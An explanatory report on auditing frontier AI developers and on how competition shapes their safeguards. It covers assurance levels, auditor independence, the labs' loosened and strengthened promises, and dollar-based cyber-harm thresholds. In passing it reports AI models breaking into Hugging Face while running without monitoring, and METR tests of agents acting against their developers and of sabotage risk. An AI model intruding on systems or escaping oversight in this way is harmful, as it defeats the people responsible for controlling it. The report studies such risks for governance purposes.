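### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI gives outside testers substantial access, but decides case by case how much. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, the company answered an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. However, the answers came from OpenAI, so they were most useful if the company was honest and knew of any problems. Outside testers can also improve a product. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to strengthen GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

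Less evidence is available about Google. It joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risk that AI agents inside these companies could act against their developers' intentions. All four let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). For 2026, METR's incomplete list of updates includes reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems but none devoted to Google's.

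Of these examples, the pilot comes closest to an audit that allows comparison between companies, because one organisation asked the same question at four companies in the same month. But the pilot covered only one kind of risk, and the organisation didn't check whether the companies had followed their frameworks.

### How compliance reviews could work

Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of a compliance review, so that a company could begin cheaply and do more later.

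| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject specialists |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Method | Use the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
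| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| If the company fails | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would reassure outsiders very little, because a company could fail it, truthfully announce that a review had taken place, and release its model on schedule. More demanding reviews would turn a company's promises into specific rules that reviewers could test. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that nobody can copy them without a second person's approval. But whoever writes the rules also decides how strict the promise is, so companies would need to publish the rules for outsiders to compare results.

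### Audits with graded levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would verify a company's safety claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice. A company with a weak framework could then no longer earn a clean result just by following it. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models the public never uses and how executives make safety decisions.

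In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence readers can place in its findings. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

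METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as wide access to internal data, but the November study covered only the acceleration of AI research. With these levels, readers would know that one company's pass at AAL-1 and another's at AAL-2 were not equally strong.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, because a new model or filter can make an audit out of date within days. They suggest combining periodic inspections with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. This would have been a better way to catch Anthropic's classifier gap than an annual visit. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could benefit from more auditing. That is a reason to examine the costs carefully, but companies and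 governments would need similar expertise to design an alternative.

### Secrecy

Companies withhold some evidence because it could help attackers or competitors. An auditor can read this evidence and publish only a conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer who sees both can tell readers whether the redacted passages would change their minds.

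Every auditor with access is another possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Companies can reduce this risk by letting auditors read documents only in secure rooms, recording which files they open, and dividing the most sensitive material among different people.

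These precautions work better for dangerous test questions than for the evidence behind METR's November study. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and almost any detailed account of how the company speeds up research might do that. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check an auditor's reasoning without competitors seeing it.

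### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, to work inside the company, and both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion each in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and its relationship with Accenture fits that standard poorly.

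Anthropic acknowledges the problem and said that funding should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither arrangement existed yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it added that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. With a pool, every developer could pay into a fund that assigned the auditors, so no company could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

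An auditor that takes no fee still depends on developers for access, so it is not fully independent. This applies even to METR, which wasn't paid for its Mythos 5.1 test and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A company that disliked one review could offer less access for the next. Standard terms of access, set by someone other than the developer, would reduce this pressure on auditors.

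### Short testing windows and scarce auditors

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic rather than its own tests. More computing power can partly make up for limited time. Showing that a model's success rate is below 5% takes 59 failed runs. If each lasted as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest network, they would take about 38 days one after another, or about four days if ten ran at once. But people still have to design the tests and work out why a model failed, and more computing power speeds up that work much less.

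Companies could also separate some reviews from product launches. METR ran its pilot with four companies over a fixed month, regardless of what they were releasing. Such a review can examine monitoring and internal use without delaying a release, though it may miss the risks of a model released the following week.

Few organisations have all the skills an audit needs. Homewood and colleagues judge that the Big Four firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR have the opposite strengths and little spare capacity. Joint teams would combine their skills, but contracts would be more complicated and it would be less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

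Anthropic has argued that broader external review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would give people a reason to build them. Placing a team of six at each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by 2025 would take 72 people, which seems achievable, but they would need unusual expertise. Demand will also grow when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits in 2028. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, so that rapid growth doesn't fill the field with firms that do superficial audits.

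### Whether employees can speak to auditors

Auditors learn about some problems only if employees feel able to mention them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a release.

This concern became more concrete on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

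The researchers rejected that explanation and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share more than company rules allow. OpenAI also did not cut off all outside scrutiny. METR published its test of the company's monitoring on 22 October, although it may have done the work before the dismissals.

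Even if OpenAI acted fairly, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. Before an audit, the company and the auditor could also agree in writing on what information staff may share, and let someone outside the company's management settle disputes about it.

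## How competition between developers affects safeguards

Strict safeguards take time and computing power, and they lose a developer customers. Outsiders can rarely tell a strict threshold from a lax one, so a developer may get little credit for a strict one. Anterola and colleagues argue that this could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened written promises since 2024, and both have tied some of those changes to what rivals do or might do. The safeguards they use have mostly become stronger over the same period.

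### How a race to the bottom would work

Heron's developer paid for a laboratory trial and new classifiers. A competitor with an equally capable model avoided both by setting its warning score at 80% instead of 60%. Both companies can truthfully announce that each has a biology threshold and followed it. The competitor launches months earlier, runs its model more cheaply and turns away fewer biologists with legitimate questions. Customers notice these advantages but not the difference in warning scores. When Heron's developer next revises its framework, it has a commercial reason to raise its score to 80% too. If it does, the competitor loses its advantage and has the same reason to raise its own score to 90%.

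Safeguards vary widely in how much they burden developers and users. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that tighter security in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop users' legitimate work, including tasks that didn't seem related to cybersecurity. Anthropic found that it could unilaterally introduce its current protections against biological and chemical weapons at reasonable cost. Competition should put less pressure on those protections than on defences against a government's best hackers, which would be far more expensive.

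A race between developers can also stall early on. Some large customers ask about safety before they buy, and a developer whose model caused a disaster could lose much more than it gained by launching sooner.

### Two games between developers

Comparable thresholds would let each developer check whether the others were strict. Whether that would be enough to keep them all strict depends on what a developer gains by being the only one to loosen its thresholds. In the two games below, two developers each choose strict or weak thresholds. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better for the developer.

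| A developer's payoff | Both strict | Both weak | It alone is weak | It alone is strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more point by choosing weak thresholds, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival's thresholds are strict, and 2 instead of 1 if they are weak. Both developers therefore choose weak thresholds and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both chose strict ones. Proving to a developer that its rival is strict doesn't change this, because the developer still gains by choosing weak thresholds.

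A penalty helps if a developer expects to lose more than 1 from it on average. If inspectors catch only a quarter of weak developers, the penalty has to be above 4. If comparable thresholds let them catch three quarters, it only has to be above 1.33. The penalty could also be a lost government contract or the departure of good researchers, but customers and staff can impose it only if they can see which developers are weak.

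The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A developer that is weak while its rival is strict gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both were strict, perhaps because one careless company would damage public trust in the whole industry. Each developer does best by matching its rival. With these payoffs, a developer should be strict if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be strict. Proof that the rival is strict raises that likelihood to 100%, so neither developer needs the threat of a penalty.

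Trust is harder to establish among many developers. Suppose twelve companies play the stag hunt, and one company with weak safeguards spoils the benefit of strictness for the rest. If a company is 90% sure that each of its 11 rivals will be strict, and the rivals choose independently, the chance that all 11 will be strict is only 31%. The company would need to be about 94% sure of each rival before strictness became the better choice.

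Developers also make this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers might both stay strict because each expects the other to respond to any loosening by switching to weak safeguards permanently. A developer that loosens secretly then gains 1 per release until its rival finds out, and loses 1 per release afterwards. If each developer values a payoff one release later at 80% of the same payoff now, secret loosening leaves it worse off overall if the rival finds out after three releases, but better off if the rival takes four. Comparable thresholds could therefore help even without a regulator, by letting rivals notice loosening sooner.

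It's hard to tell from companies' statements which game they are playing. Anthropic has written that it would adopt stronger protections if its competitors did, which fits a stag hunt. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise without having to strengthen its protections, as long as its rivals' protections stayed weak. A stag hunt could also turn into a prisoner's dilemma if being first to automate AI research became so valuable that the payoff for being the only developer with weak protections rose from 3 to 5.

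### When knowing more about rivals increases the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much the winner gave up for safety. In this model, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own capabilities and those of their rivals.

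Teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a cut would win the race or only make a disaster more likely. Knowing its position can also make a leading team more careful, because a team 60 points ahead can give up much more of its lead for safety than a team 5 points ahead. But in the model, the harm from teams knowing their positions outweighs this benefit.

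The result doesn't transfer directly to today's market, where several developers sell competing models at once and there is no single final prize. It also concerns what developers know about each other's capabilities, while the stag hunt depends on what they know about each other's safeguards. An auditor could confirm that a company had applied the protections it promised without publishing scores that show how close it is to its rivals. But the two kinds of information can't be kept completely separate. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, competitors learned roughly how far they had to go.

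### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

A marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may then loosen its requirements in that area only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

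OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than a rival slows a race to the bottom but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. If the rival's filters stopped 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own rate from 99% to 51% and still comply. OpenAI couldn't go below the rival, so the clause alone wouldn't keep lowering safeguards across the industry. But if every company adopted it, the others could all settle just above the weakest one.

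The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but it works poorly when several companies reason the same way. For example, three companies might offer equally capable models without safeguards, all available to the same 100 attackers. If one company added perfect safeguards, the attackers would use the other two models. Each company can therefore correctly report that its model adds no risk, even though the three models together help 100 attackers.

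OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this risk has influenced a decision. It also doesn't link this passage to the clause, though a strict reader could argue that the clause's conditions should apply here too.

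AI Lab Watch, otherwise a harsh critic of the framework, approves of the clause because OpenAI promises to admit it and provide evidence if it loosens its safeguards. AI Lab Watch doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but considers a public promise better than none. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, so the clause's conditions have not been publicly tested in that case.

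Better comparisons between companies would make it easier to police, and to use, the clause that lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a rival lacks them without evidence that outsiders now struggle to get. If an auditor supplied that evidence, OpenAI would have to prove that its own safeguards were still stricter, but it would also have the justification it needed to loosen them.

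Google DeepMind says its measures work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes a limit on what one company can achieve, and doesn't by itself permit the company to do less. The limit applies more to some dangers than others. A criminal refused by one model can try another, so the effectiveness of filters depends heavily on what rivals do. But a company that monitors its own models for harmful behaviour reduces that risk even if no other company does.

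OpenAI set a firmer rule in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. The company says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigation. The rule has no exception for a rival's release, though OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

### Downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep its safeguards in force. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Sebastian Raschka used general benchmarks to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

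If downloadable models stay as far behind in cyber capability as they are now, one as good at hacking as Astra was at its September release would appear around March or April 2027. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay within a few leading American labs for long. Its restrictions on Astra therefore offer temporary protection, giving defenders time to find and repair software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A few months may help less in biology, because developing vaccines and improving laboratory screening can take much longer.

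A downloadable model at OpenAI's High level would make the marginal-risk clause much easier to use. OpenAI could argue that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and it could easily stay more protective than that rival, because users can remove a downloaded model's protections. The main remaining limit would be the condition on overall risk, which would still matter because large models are expensive and difficult to run. For example, if 1,000 people would misuse a convenient public product but only 200 of them could run a downloaded model, removing the product's safeguards would help another 800.

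A closed developer's lead over downloadable models limits how long it can delay a release and still be ahead. Spending one month on extra safeguards uses up a sixth of a six-month lead, but a third of a three-month lead. An agreement between the leading American companies wouldn't remove the pressure to release quickly unless the developers of downloadable models joined it or stayed far enough behind.

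### Why Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic's policy has always allowed some response to rivals, but the exception has grown. Williams and Freund trace this change through three versions of the policy. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

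Before version 3.0 of its policy, introduced in February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from more modest commitments, and plans to adopt the stronger protections it recommends to the industry only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped version 2.2's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which many readers had taken as a promise to pause.

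Anthropic's main reason is that it can't control the total risk alone. If it slowed down while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, and that the US political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case. It could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

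Another reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The vaguer the threshold, the easier it is for staff to give in to that incentive, because they can always ask for one more study. Milder consequences should make a crossing easier to admit, but they also mean that the admission protects people less. Letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would have addressed the incentive without weakening the consequences.

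Events since then only partly support this reasoning. OpenAI declared Astra Critical despite its rule on halting development, but only once it considered its safeguards sufficient, when the declaration had few consequences for it. Anthropic reportedly activated part of its own policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. This was just before its stock market listing, an awkward time to draw attention to a danger. Lighter consequences may have made Anthropic more willing to declare a crossing, or the evidence may have become too strong to ignore.

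Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem but disagree with parts of Anthropic's response. They think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would, in their view, have much less effect. They worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new Risk Reports and public safety goals. They also argue that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models.

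Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new version more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections.

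Their last criticism is that a company that sees regulation as the only solution should campaign harder for it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for AI legislation and lists steps the company has voluntarily taken towards them.

### Have standards fallen?

Companies have changed their promises and practices in both directions.

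| Date | Change | Direction | Link to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for rivals | Looser | Applies if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its marginal-risk clause | Looser, with conditions | Applies after a rival's release |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser | None stated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops a promise of outside audits of its risk scorecards | Looser | None stated |
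| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds new kinds of risk to its framework | Stricter | None stated |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | Looser | Fear of falling behind |
| February 2026 | Anthropic promises to try to match rivals' more effective safeguards at similar cost | Stricter | Depends on rivals' safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and requires more monitoring | Stricter | None stated |
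| November 2026 | OpenAI lets outside assessors work inside the company | Stricter | Follows a similar step by Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Stricter | Unclear |

Some of the loosening is smaller than it sounds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after mitigation, so both rules allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model if it had enough safeguards. The audit promise that OpenAI dropped had also had little effect because, according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had ignored it.

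OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion was a clearer retreat. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would cover it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that some of the problem needed a response from society but thought OpenAI should still track it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, widened the range of risks in its framework that September (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

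Anthropic's release pause is the strongest recent evidence that a company will accept a cost that its rivals may not share. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to take a similar step. The pause covers general release, so the company could still improve its models internally. By 2 December, it had not revised its main safety policy to reflect the pause. It plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

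Anthropic has also met a non-binding goal early. The goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed this in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company judged its own success, but the example shows that a non-binding goal can still lead to stronger safeguards.

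Companies also copy stricter practices. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and reports that some companies later added biological weapons classifiers like its own. Anthropic has an interest in claiming such influence, so OpenAI's own account is better evidence. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed how it chose which risks to track.

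A more recent case of possible copying involves outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced broader access for a METR team working inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but it had also just faced public criticism for dismissing three safety researchers. The same assessors may also have approached both companies.

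Overall, the companies have weakened their promises about future models and strengthened their safeguards on current ones. People aren't necessarily safer as a result, because the models have also become more dangerous. If a company cuts the share of dangerous requests that get through from 10% to 2%, but each one that does can now do ten times as much harm, the expected harm doubles.

### What would show that competition was the cause

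Competition explains why a company weakened a promise only if it would have kept the promise without rivals. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, isn't currently achievable, even for a monopolist. OpenAI's argument about persuasion would also apply to a company with no competitors. Anthropic's fear of falling behind depends on having rivals, so its dropped promise to pause is the best documented case of competitive pressure. The evidence is still mostly Anthropic's own explanation, and a company could blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway.

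Patterns across companies would be more convincing evidence that competition loosens safeguards. If it does, companies should loosen theirs soon after a rival's release, and more often in fields where a rival is close behind than in fields where they have a large lead. Changes that all companies make at the same time would be weaker evidence, because the companies also read the same research and face the same politics.

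Internal records could settle whether competition weakened safeguards in individual cases. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was running without monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Competition would be a much better explanation if the records showed that staff had asked for monitoring and managers had refused because it would delay a launch.

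## Common minimum thresholds based on expected harm

Under a common minimum threshold, all developers use the same test and the same trigger point, and each may act sooner but not later. If Heron's developer and its competitor shared such a threshold, neither could gain by quietly raising its warning score. Choosing a trigger is hard because companies describe danger so differently. Anterola and colleagues suggest first translating the thresholds into expected harm, which for cyberattacks means dollars of damage per year. They propose a trigger for cyberattacks but find too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

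### Converting cyber thresholds into dollars

For each type of attack, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Criminals would do much of this damage even without AI. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate how much more harm each of ten types of attack would cause with an AI model than without one, and add up the differences. They then adjust the total for the release condition, multiplying it by 1 for public access and by a smaller number for tighter access.

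A model reaches OpenAI's High level through its abilities, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm. Stating both thresholds in dollars would make them comparable. To do this, an evaluator would estimate how many more attacks the ability makes possible and how often they succeed. Like Koessler and colleagues, Anterola and colleagues want such estimates to inform where companies set capability thresholds, and leave release decisions to a broader review.

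Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage worldwide each year. The estimate comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and gave a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes spending on defence as well as direct losses. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among the ten types of attack, from password phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure.

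### The phishing example

Phishing has the most attempts of the ten types. The calculation assumes that a publicly available AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed instead of the usual 10%.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
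| Added attempts only | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| All attempts, if existing attackers also improve | 96 million | 12% | $10,000 | $115.2 billion |

Anterola and colleagues count only the added attempts, so they put the extra harm from phishing at $19.2 billion. This assumes existing phishing gangs carry on as before. If the gangs also use the AI model and reach the 12% success rate, the extra harm is $115.2 billion minus $80 billion, or $35.2 billion.

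The paper supports both readings. Its general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, which gives the higher figure, but its results table defines the 12% as the success rate of the added attempts alone, which gives the lower one. The higher figure seems more realistic for phishing, because experienced criminals would presumably also use a tool that makes newcomers better than them.

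The choice matters even more for the total. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. If existing attackers also improve at the six types of attack that ordinary criminals carry out, the total rises to about $164 billion. The same calculation would not make sense for the other four types, which involve elite attackers. The paper's success rates for those types describe inexperienced newcomers who mostly fail, so applying them to experts would make AI appear to reduce harm.

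### Release conditions

The same model can do very different amounts of harm depending on who can use it.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

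Some multipliers vary with the attacker. The multiplier for vetting is 0.001 for amateurs, because vetting keeps out nearly all of them, and 0.09 for governments, which can set up a front company or pose as a legitimate customer. Downloadable weights count double because users can copy the model, remove its protections and build it into automated tools.

Anterola and colleagues also use the multipliers to work out how good a company's safeguards would have to be. To bring $67.9 billion down to a benchmark of $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. It could do this, for example, if its vetting kept out 90% of would-be attackers and its filters stopped 85% of what the rest tried to do. For a benchmark of $500 million, the target is about 0.7%.

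No published figure shows whether a company meets such a target. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared with the 1.5%, because that test left out the production filters and didn't cover repeated attempts, stolen accounts or stolen weights. An auditor would need to measure how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers evade monitoring and how well the company protects its weights.

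Whether vetted access could exceed $1 billion depends on whether existing criminals also improve, the question raised by the phishing example. With the paper's total, vetted access stays below $1 billion even if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, the top of the range. If existing criminals also improve, vetted access adds about $0.8 billion in the central case and $1.6 billion at the top of the range. Anterola and colleagues describe their result for vetted access as sensitive to the inputs and draw a firm conclusion only about public access.

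### The proposed trigger

The proposed trigger is a result on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, rather than a dollar amount. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model fully completed the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Every developer would use the same test software, and evaluators would fix the number of attempts in advance.

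Anterola and colleagues prefer this rule to a cut-off such as a 5% success rate, because a company could always dispute why the number should be 5% and not 10%. No model had fully completed the attack before 2026, so they see the first completions as a real change in what AI can do. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered stronger safeguards in April 2026, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

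Two higher triggers would follow, the first for models that find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them, and the second for models that break into well-defended targets from start to finish without help. The paper separates them because these abilities develop at different speeds. It cites an analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear.

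### What the dollar estimate adds

The expected-harm calculation doesn't explain why the trigger should be set at the first full completion of the simulated attack. It gives $49.9 billion of added harm a year for an AI model that never completes the attack, about 50 times the benchmark, and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed it twice in ten attempts. The estimates are close because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, and the calculation assumes that AI helps with these equally whether or not it can break into a company network.

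A company that relied on the dollar figures would therefore have to act long before the trigger. Its safeguards would have to cut effective use of a model that never completes the attack to 2% of public access, almost as strict as the 1.5% for Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues reply that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. In their view, the calculation shows why a completion matters and which release conditions deserve scrutiny. That position is consistent, but it makes the common minimum a capability threshold like the companies' own. Its advantage is that all companies would use the same test, which they could agree to do without estimating harm.

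The calculation could identify a trigger if it counted only the harm that depends on the ability in question. In the paper's figures, breaking into large companies adds about $300 million of harm a year for each percentage point of success in the simulation. The added harm reaches $1 billion at a success rate of about 3.3%, close to the proposed trigger of "any completion". This assumes that a model succeeds as often against real companies as in the simulation, which had no active defenders. To show with 95% confidence that a model was below 3.3%, evaluators would need 89 attempts without a success.

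### One success in ten attempts, or none

Anterola and colleagues want to avoid a trigger that depends on a single lucky run, so they use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which true success rates are compatible with the results of a few attempts. Their trigger applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

| Full completions | 95% interval for the true success rate | Trigger applies? |
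|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | No |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero doesn't protect against a lucky run. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so even one success in 1,000 attempts puts the lower end above zero. The rule is therefore the same as "any completion".

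One success proves that a model can complete the attack, provided the test worked properly. But whether a weak model gets that one success depends heavily on how often it tries. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. All companies would need to give their models the same number of attempts, or those that tested more thoroughly would trigger the rule more often.

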